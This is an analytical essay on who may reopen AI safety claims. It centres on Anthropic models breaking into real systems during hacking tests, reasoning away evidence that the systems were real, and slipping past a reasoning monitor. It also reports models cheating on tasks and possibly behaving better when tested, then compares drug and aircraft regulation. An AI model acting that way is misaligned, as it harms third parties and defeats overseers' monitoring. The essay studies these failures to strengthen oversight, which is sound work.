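Anthropic's first search missed some records because of a mistake in choosing which ones to search. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found another set of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, three months earlier than any of the others. The July result had therefore understated the number of incidents and dated the first one too late.

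Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It explained the method in an assessment published on 9 September. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

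Finding all four incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what the four looked like, and all four incidents came from hacking tests built by the same partner. A stronger check would have been to hide invented incidents of different kinds among the records and count how many the search found.

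The three incidents found in July immediately disproved the containment claim, since Anthropic had believed that the test machines were offline. They did not disprove any claim about the filters on released models, because Anthropic had left those filters off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and that a similar filter in one mode of Claude Code would have blocked two. This supports the safeguard claim for customers, although the incident that the Claude Code filter would have missed shows that their protection depends on which product they use.

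### The revised explanation

The claim about the models' own behaviour was harder to judge, and Anthropic changed its mind on it. In its July account, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of a simulation. Much of the evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet simulated.

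By 31 August Anthropic was attributing the incidents to both weak operational security and two alignment problems. In September it described the first problem as biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and the second as recklessness in pursuing a task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

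The new account rested on experiments in which researchers restarted the models at chosen points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. For Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Both results are hard to explain if the model had made an honest mistake. Measurements of its internal activity supported the same conclusion, but only weakly.

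The events that counted against one claim in July counted against a different one in September and required a different fix. If the models had only misunderstood where they were, better isolation and clearer instructions would have been enough to close the matter. If they also tend to explain away inconvenient evidence, isolation hides the tendency without removing it. Anthropic has since added tests for both problems to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of one task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause in training.

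Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and serious recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A safety case that relies on such monitors has to allow for reasoning that sounds sincere but is wrong.

A developer that discloses quickly will sometimes have to correct itself. Within four days of starting its search, Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach, which was more useful to them than a full explanation in September would have been. But it could have published the facts in July and said that the cause was still undetermined. Readers who accepted the first explanation had reason to think the behaviour claim still held, and for some weeks they had no way of knowing otherwise.

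### Moving a rating because of uncertainty

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, between the first explanation and the revised one. It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. Constantin reports that Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that it was responding to increased uncertainty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report, treats the change as a precaution that the formal reasoning did not require.

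Should uncertainty alone move a rating? If a rating expresses expected harm, it should. Let q be the probability that the developer's arguments are sound, r₁ the risk if they are, and r₂ the risk if they are not. The overall risk is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂.

Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year if the safety arguments are right (r₁) and 1 in 1,000 a year if they are wrong (r₂). At 99% confidence in the arguments, the overall risk is about 2 in 100,000. At 90%, it is about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the arguments are wrong. The overall risk has risen more than fivefold, although r₁ has not changed. If the boundary between "very low" and "low" were at 5 in 100,000, the rating would have to change.

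Mowshowitz reaches the same view without the arithmetic, arguing that the uncertainty would justify "low" even for someone who broadly accepted Anthropic's claims. One of those claims is that a model plotting serious harm would need several attempts and Anthropic would notice at least one. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic did not notice its models breaking into real systems until OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. The objection is fair but not decisive, because the intrusions happened in an outside partner's tests, which nobody was watching in real time, and Anthropic's claim concerned places that it does monitor. However, the need for repeated attempts does little to help detection if one fault hides them all, as the setting on the contractors' platforms hid every alert.

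The August change was a response to the incidents, which were undercutting defeaters, and not only to uncertainty. A general feeling that the world has become harder to predict would justify raising every rating at once, with no way to lower them again. A developer that raises a rating because of an undercutting defeater should identify which step in its argument has become less certain and say what evidence would restore confidence in it. The experiments Anthropic published in September supplied some of the evidence that the August change had lacked. They showed real misalignment, more severe than any the company had described in earlier model documentation. But the models also stuck to their assigned tasks and didn't try to hide what they had done, which is some reason against rating the risk above "low".

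A critic could object that Anthropic was inconsistent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was also less sure than before about its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. But Anthropic kept that rating at "low". This may be reasonable if "low" covers a wide enough range to include the added uncertainty. However, Anthropic expresses its ratings in words, so outsiders can't tell how close a risk is to the next rating up. A risk can also rise without a change of rating. In an earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

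The decision to raise the rating involved bargaining as well as argument. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal documents and messages. The review, which Anthropic published, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one part of the section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The higher rating does not seem to have restrained the company much, since Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

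Anthropic also changed two of its thresholds for judging its models. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It is now whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Constantin, Anthropic accepts that its models may give such attackers significant help, but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. This resembles what Pinch and Bijker called closure by redefinition. The new wording may be justified, and substitution for experts may be the greater danger. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at only one path. Either way, the August report's finding that the threshold was not met does not confirm the February report's finding, because the threshold changed between them.

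### What METR has reported

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR appears not to have published any findings from this investigation by early December, so the revised explanation still rests on Anthropic's own work.

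METR has published two reviews of parts of the August Risk Report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers, who called their work relatively lightweight, did not have the broader access that METR negotiated for the incidents, so their review checks Anthropic's reasoning but not the underlying events. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. A week after the review appeared, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed it under a heading about METR questioning the report's methodology.

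For the second review, on 5 November, METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those in existence on 15 July, was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which cast doubt on one of the statements supporting the low-risk conclusion. Such a threshold is meant to prompt extra care before the risk becomes high, so crossing it unnoticed would be a failure even if no harm followed.

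### What a look-back cannot find

A look-back can find an event only if someone recorded it and kept the record, the search includes that record, and whoever reads it recognises what it shows. Anthropic's first search left out the runs that contained the fourth incident. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning read the record but did not recognise what it showed. A better search can correct both failures because the records still exist.

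No search can find an event that left no record. The setting on the contractors' platforms had stopped the system from logging alerts, but the conversations survived, and a model could read them a year later. If the setting had deleted those too, Anthropic would have had nothing to review and would have found no misuse whether or not any had occurred. Suppose a company records 90% of its models' activity and its search recognises 80% of the dangerous events in those records. If dangerous events are recorded as often as other activity, the company will find 72% of them, and even a perfect search would find only 90%. The true share may be much lower, because people who want to avoid notice look for places where nobody keeps records.

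Sometimes only people outside the developer have records of an event. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic learned of the stolen key from a tip. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no record. A developer that reports finding no problems in its past records should therefore say how much of its models' activity those records cover, and ask the partners, vendors and customers who hold the rest to search theirs.

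## Who may reopen an accepted claim and who decides

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic was searching its own test records for something similar. An outsider with the same suspicion could have published it, but could not have opened a single transcript. There are four powers to consider: to raise a doubt, to see the evidence, to compel an answer, and to withdraw permission to use the model. Everyone has the first. For Anthropic's models, the other three are spread roughly like this:

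| Who | See the evidence | Compel an answer | Withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | All of it | Yes | Yes |
| Board | Full Risk Reports and internal criticism of them | Yes | By replacing executives, or by refusing approval in one special case |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same | Can require an outside review | By refusing approval in the same special case |
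| METR | What Anthropic agrees to share | No | No |
| Employees | Full Risk Reports for at least 200 of them | Can set off an investigation of rule-breaking | No |
| European Commission | Can demand it | Yes, with fines | Yes, within the EU |
| A single member of Congress | What Anthropic chooses to send | No | No |
| The public | What Anthropic publishes | Only through a court | Only through a court |

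### Inside the company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy. The company's specialists draft each Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and both the draft and the criticism go to these two officials. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees whose job is to hold the company to its public mission.

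The board and the Trust must both approve the report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose much of the same risk.

Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Constantin and Mowshowitz both noted that it had not done so by the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. There appears to be no public record of a request since. METR got much wider access to the company in October, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) attributes this to the company's own September commitment to stronger outside assessment.

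The Trust's power to request a review is also limited. The review may be private, and the policy does not require the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer to change anything in response. The Trust can ensure that a claim is re-examined, but it cannot treat the claim as undecided in the meantime.

The policy requires outside review only when two conditions hold: the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and its public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. The board or the Trust can declare that the second condition holds, but the first depends on Anthropic's own assessment of its model. Outsiders may well interpret such a threshold differently, as METR did in November with the early-warning threshold for automated research.

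### Three reviews by METR

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was very low or low, but with each review it found Anthropic's case for that conclusion weaker and relied more on other evidence.

| Review | Claim | Time since the model's release | METR's view of the argument | Other evidence METR used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
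| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | About five months | Good enough, with three significant issues | Experience with earlier models |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | About five weeks | Several steps weak | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | About three months | Inadequate | METR's own tests, and no public reports of such automation |

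All three reviews came after release, so none could have informed the decision to release the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic planned to publish the sabotage report itself only after launch.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned how much training had rewarded the model for reasoning that looks innocent, since a model under that pressure may learn to leave other reasoning out of its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no power to compel an answer, but a specific, informed question was enough to make Anthropic re-examine the claim.

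METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's figures, including estimates of the increase in effective computation used to train the newer model.

The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, objected mainly that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. In one set of METR's own software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs, and METR took this kind of behaviour as a sign that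 the assessment might have missed other things.

By the third review, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of the 16 thought so. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, three of them had originally thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and one never directly answered the question.

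A worse fault was that the lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen people who put it at zero. The survey's instructions also said that it was meant to help rule the capability in or out, and METR thought this wording might nudge respondents towards ruling it out.

METR objected to the reasoning as well as the survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously.

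### Reopening the argument and leaving the conclusion closed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record in public use also suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

METR could consistently reject the survey and accept Anthropic's conclusion, because the survey's faults weakened the support for the claim without showing that it was false. After setting the survey aside, METR found other support, so the conclusion had a basis whenever METR was in a position to judge it. METR reopened only Anthropic's argument for the conclusion. A regulator who agreed with METR would have had grounds to demand a better survey, but not to take the model off the market.

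When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, nobody had months of public use to draw on. METR saw some unpublished material that made the risk look lower, but still thought outside evidence was necessary. If METR is right, Anthropic reached a correct conclusion before it had shown that the conclusion was correct. A developer that repeats the survey for a stronger model will again have no record of public use on release day to make up for the survey's faults, and the next conclusion may be wrong. METR's review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that followed.

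### How much a quiet record proves

As a count of disasters, a few weeks without a major incident add almost nothing to a safety case. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for about four weeks when METR finished its March review. If major incidents happened at random at a steady rate, four weeks without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in four weeks, or 39 a year, which is higher than anyone feared.

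It is stronger evidence about what the model can do, provided that people would have noticed a dangerous property. We can then treat it like a capability test that found nothing and use the earlier formula. The detection rate, d, is the chance that people would have noticed a dangerous property by now if the model had it.

Suppose that, before release, there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field. If it could, many users would have had reason to try it and some would have reported the result, so the chance of a report within three months might be 80%. If none has appeared by then, the 10% falls to about 2%. Now suppose there was also a 10% chance that the model tends to sabotage work when it is unlikely to get caught. Such sabotage might come to light only 5% of the time, so three months without a report would lower that chance only to about 9.5%. The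 absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence for the conclusion METR accepted in May than for the one it accepted in March.

METR's wording in March allows for some of this. It mentions the absence of "dramatic new capability demonstrations" as well as of incidents, and a model with limited abilities is less likely to carry out sabotage that matters. But the absence of reported incidents may also mean that nobody is looking for them. A Claude model had already broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. This does not contradict METR, because it did not happen in public use, but it does suggest that d is lower than one might guess.

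### Employees

Staff can often see the evidence and know which answers to doubt, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Anthropic employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously and to someone who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. But an employee who thinks everyone followed the procedure and still reached the wrong conclusion has no comparable right to an investigation, although the company invites internal criticism of its Risk Reports.

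A dispute at OpenAI about what staff may tell an outside reviewer ended in the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

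The three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers sent the letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) lists the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group among the recipients. The letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

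There is no public evidence that establishes which account is right. Both could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. Either way, the case is likely to make outside review harder. METR's check on Anthropic's answers in 2025 depended on employees volunteering to talk. Staff who are unsure what they may disclose will say less than they are allowed to, leaving reviewers with the official answers.

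Written permission would help employees share confidential information with outside investigators. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the 2026 incidents, for example, gives employees that permission. The law helps less. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

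### Regulators and legislators

In the European Union a regulator has all four powers over the most advanced models, at least on paper. A panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can demand documents from the developer and access to the model, which it can evaluate itself or through experts it appoints. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

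Under these rules, a suspicion can lead to a test, and the developer has to change its safeguards only if the test goes badly. This avoids a problem with the NRC's reopening rule, which may require a critic to predict the result of a test that only the licence holder can run. But a critic cannot force an alert, because the panel decides whether to send one.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and by early December it does not appear to have announced an evaluation, restriction or recall under them. Four months is a short time, and a request for documents could easily go unreported.

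A member of Congress without the backing of a committee can do much less, because a single member cannot issue a subpoena. In August, Congressman Greg Casar led a group of members who asked Anthropic about the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. The company replied two weeks later, but in a second letter Casar (2026) complained that it had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also objected to Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents, because nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

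He was right to ask about other incidents, since Anthropic had found the fourth in August while gathering material for METR. In this case, a reviewer with access to the company had more effect than an elected official without it.

### The public

Members of the public can draw attention to a doubt. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks Anthropic is taking, published the day before the company's initial public offering in November. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Hiscott and Hendrycks, organised the statement. It may influence investors and politicians, but it contains no specific question for Anthropic to answer and gives the signatories no new evidence.

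A lawsuit can do more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe new suits against AI companies over loss of control of their models. But a plaintiff usually needs money and an injury, so lawsuits tend to become possible only after the harm that the safety claim was supposed to rule out has happened.

### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

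The developer knows most about the model. METR dropped or softened several objections to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after Anthropic explained things privately, and a decider who hadn't heard the explanations might have reopened the claim for bad reasons. METR also said it lacked the expertise in biological and chemical weapons and in cybersecurity to examine one of Anthropic's premises in depth. However, an independent decider can ask the developer to explain, as METR did, and can hire specialists. The developer can also be wrong despite knowing more, as Anthropic was when it first answered a question about the pressure on its model's reasoning.

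A better argument for letting developers decide is that they can act quickly. Anthropic blocked the stolen key to its models within 90 minutes of learning about it, while METR took about four to ten weeks for each of the three reviews. A company shouldn't have to wait that long for permission to stop something dangerous. But speed matters far less when the decision is to carry on, and a hurried developer can get it wrong, as OpenAI did when its hacking tests resumed in July.

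The third argument concerns information about its safety work that Anthropic says it cannot publish, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. This seems to be true. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and judged that publishing them would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much about the risk. METR did think that Anthropic could have published some information in one passage with little harm.

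That is a reason to keep some evidence from the public, but an independent decider bound to secrecy could still see it. However, secrecy gives the developer some control over what the reviewer may say. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's reviews in March and May, and it still had that right over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October. For the November review, METR describes only a right to remove non-public information, and METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended on the removed information. This is an improvement because readers can at least learn that something was removed.

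### The case for an independent decider

An old legal principle holds that nobody should judge their own case. A developer that reopens a claim about its best model may lose revenue and fall behind its rivals, and that prospect can affect even an honest developer's judgement. After its survey, Anthropic followed up with the five people whose answers suggested a higher risk, and METR's account does not mention similar questions to the eleven whose answers were reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But if a company double-checks only unwelcome answers, its mistakes will tend to favour the answer it wants.

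Anthropic has ruled against itself by publicly correcting its February rating of biological risk and by publishing criticisms from METR and from its own model. This is to its credit, and it shows that self-judgement can work when the people in charge want it to. But it offers no protection if a developer's leaders don't want it to work, or if leaders who do want it to work come under more pressure.

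A more serious objection is that independence is hard to achieve. METR depends on developers for access, and a reviewer that expects to need another invitation may soften its criticism. Anthropic's policy tries to address this by excluding reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. It also requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewer. A public regulator does not need an invitation, but it has its own biases. People will blame it for a disaster it allowed, but seldom for keeping a useful model off the market. It may also come to trust its own staff too readily, as critics of the Oyster Creek decision could fairly say of the NRC.

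Anthropic's policy partly accepts the principle that outsiders should decide. It says that the best way to keep risks low across the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. The company is reluctant to be bound while its competitors are not. That is a reason to have a common regulator, but it does not explain why a developer that has already agreed to outside review should decide before the review is complete.

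The arguments for speed and for independence apply to different decisions, so a developer could satisfy both. Its own staff could pause a model immediately, but an independent party would have to agree before the company resumed using the model or dismissed a serious doubt about it. But executives who cannot end a pause by themselves may be slower to begin one, so the independent party would also need the power to order a pause. No outside reviewer of these companies appears to have that power, and the Commission has it only within the European Union.

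## What it costs to reopen too late or too readily

Anyone with the power to reopen a claim can make two mistakes: leaving a false claim in place, or reopening a sound one. Supporters of provisional acceptance worry more about the first, and defenders of finality about the second. Supporters of limited release hope to make both mistakes less harmful by starting small. Those who think institutions close disputes will ask who estimates the harm, and what the estimators stand to lose. AI's record is too short to show which mistake is worse, but medicine and aviation have examples of both.

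### New risks in approved drugs

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017 they had counted 123 withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public safety alerts, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

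Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals; 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were alerts. So the FDA often revised its account of a drug's risks while leaving the drug on sale. A drug can have a newly discovered risk and still do more good than harm, so the 32% is not the share of approvals that were mistaken.

The figure also depends on which events researchers count. Downing and colleagues left out ordinary labelling changes, as a BMJ blog notes. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted new warnings and precautions, and found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had at least one safety action. If it had counted only the kinds of event that Downing and colleagues did, the share would have been at most 12 of 52 (23%).

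Neither count includes unnoticed risks or separates real dangers from false alarms. The 4.2 years include the time it took for harm to occur, for someone to recognise it and for the FDA to act. Downing concluded that the FDA takes its continuing duty seriously and that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear, according to Pharmacy Times' *Safety Concerns Arise in Thirty-Two Percent of Drugs After Receiving FDA Approval*.

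Drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety events, perhaps because hurried reviewers missed things or because difficult drugs take longer to review. Quick reviews are not necessarily careless, since drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others.

### Too late: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The following week the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

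According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, FAA staff estimated in December that without a repair to MCAS, even with the directive in force, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly.

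The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019, and its head of safety told the committee that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them. The agency later said it had used the analysis to validate its directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). In February 2019 FAA officials told congressmen the crash was a "one-off". A draft FAA review that month found that Boeing had broken no rules in developing MCAS, but this did not establish that MCAS was safe.

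The estimate looks less alarming over the few months before the repair. If every aircraft carried the same risk in every year, and all 4,800 flew for 30 years, the risk was

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 10,000 aircraft-years.

If one pilot in a hundred failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash between December and July among the 387 aircraft in service by March would be roughly 3%. An official might have thought this tolerable for a short period. But if one pilot in ten failed, the chance would be about 25%.

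Boeing had evidence against the assumption about pilots. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond to this type of fault within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. The FAA could have tested ordinary airline crews on the same failure in a simulator, at little cost and without grounding any aircraft. A 3% chance of a crash was reason enough to check the assumption that kept the figure so low, even if it is debatable whether it justified grounding the fleet.

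On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed six minutes after taking off in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Within two days, regulators in China, Britain, Germany and elsewhere had grounded the aircraft. The FAA said it had no basis for doing the same. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after Boeing showed that the two flight paths were similar and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS could operate.

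The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the fleet sooner. MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that one engineer's unfinished estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. At a steady rate, that is about 1.4% over the three days the FAA waited. The FAA had some reason to wait. As AVweb explains, the first flight data were hard to interpret, and early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be involved. CNN (2023) reports that the inspector general found the delay consistent with the agency's usual processes but called those processes outdated.

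The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, before a MAX could carry passengers again, its operator had to install new flight-control software and a working alert for disagreement between sensors, adopt revised crew procedures, reroute wiring, and complete a sensor test and a readiness flight. Pilots also needed new training.

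During the grounding, investigators found that wires ran too close together in about 12 places, a problem unrelated to the crashes. Boeing also found debris such as rags and tools in about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected. Reopening one claim led people to examine others, which made the grounding longer and more useful.

A pause can be much shorter when inspectors know what to check. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, and the FAA grounded that model within hours. Several weeks later it approved an inspection procedure for the 171 aircraft, and each could return to service once it passed.

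### Rosiglitazone: restricted, then cleared

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999, shortly before the period covered by Downing and colleagues' study. In a 2007 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%.

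That result rested on only 158 heart attacks, 86 among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among the rest. Adding up the patients across all the trials gives a slightly lower heart attack rate on rosiglitazone, 0.55% against 0.59%. The increase appears when researchers compare the patients on rosiglitazone in each trial with the controls in the same trial. That is the right method, but a few more heart attacks could easily change the finding.

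In 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia mainly to patients for whom alternatives did not work, and European regulators suspended its sale. US prescriptions fell from 5.1 million in 2008 to 12,600 by 2012, according to FDA figures quoted in Drugwatch's *FDA Panel Votes in Favor of Loosening Avandia Restrictions* (2013).

The FDA also had the company commission a review of RECORD, the only trial designed to compare heart risks on rosiglitazone with those on other standard diabetes drugs. An FDA reviewer had complained that RECORD's staff mishandled some cases in the drug's favour. Researchers at Duke University therefore re-examined each reported heart attack and stroke, as Medical Xpress' *US overturns safety limits on diabetes drug* (2013) describes. They found no significant difference in a combined measure of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The Hospitalist's *Rosiglitazone*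 adds that there were more heart attacks on rosiglitazone, though not significantly more.

In November 2013 the FDA announced that it was lifting most of the restrictions on rosiglitazone. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that the RECORD data "do not confirm" the signal from 2007. The wording was apt, because the data did not rule that signal out either. RECORD's original estimate was a 14% increase in heart attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase, a range that includes the 43% figure from 2007. The new evidence weakened the case against rosiglitazone without proving the drug safe, and Duke's researchers could not recover heart attacks that the trial had never recorded.

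The FDA's reversal does not show that the 2010 restrictions were a mistake. Most patients could take another diabetes drug, so they lost little if rosiglitazone was safe and avoided heart attacks if it wasn't. The manufacturer lost much more, and lifting the restrictions did not bring back its sales. A regulator can reverse a restriction after doctors and patients have permanently switched to other drugs. AJMC's *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions, but most find action moot* reflects the general view at the time.

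### Saccharin: 23 years of doubt

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. A law called the Delaney clause barred food additives that caused cancer in animals, however small the risk to people. Vallverdú lists many objections to the evidence, including that the doses were extremely high, that there were too few animals, and that male rats seemed unusually prone to these tumours.

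The United States had already banned cyclamate, so saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left. Diabetics protested, and one congressman said the House was receiving thousands of angry letters a day. Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label and ordered more research, then repeatedly extended the arrangement. Germany rejected the cancer claim in the same year, based on its own studies.

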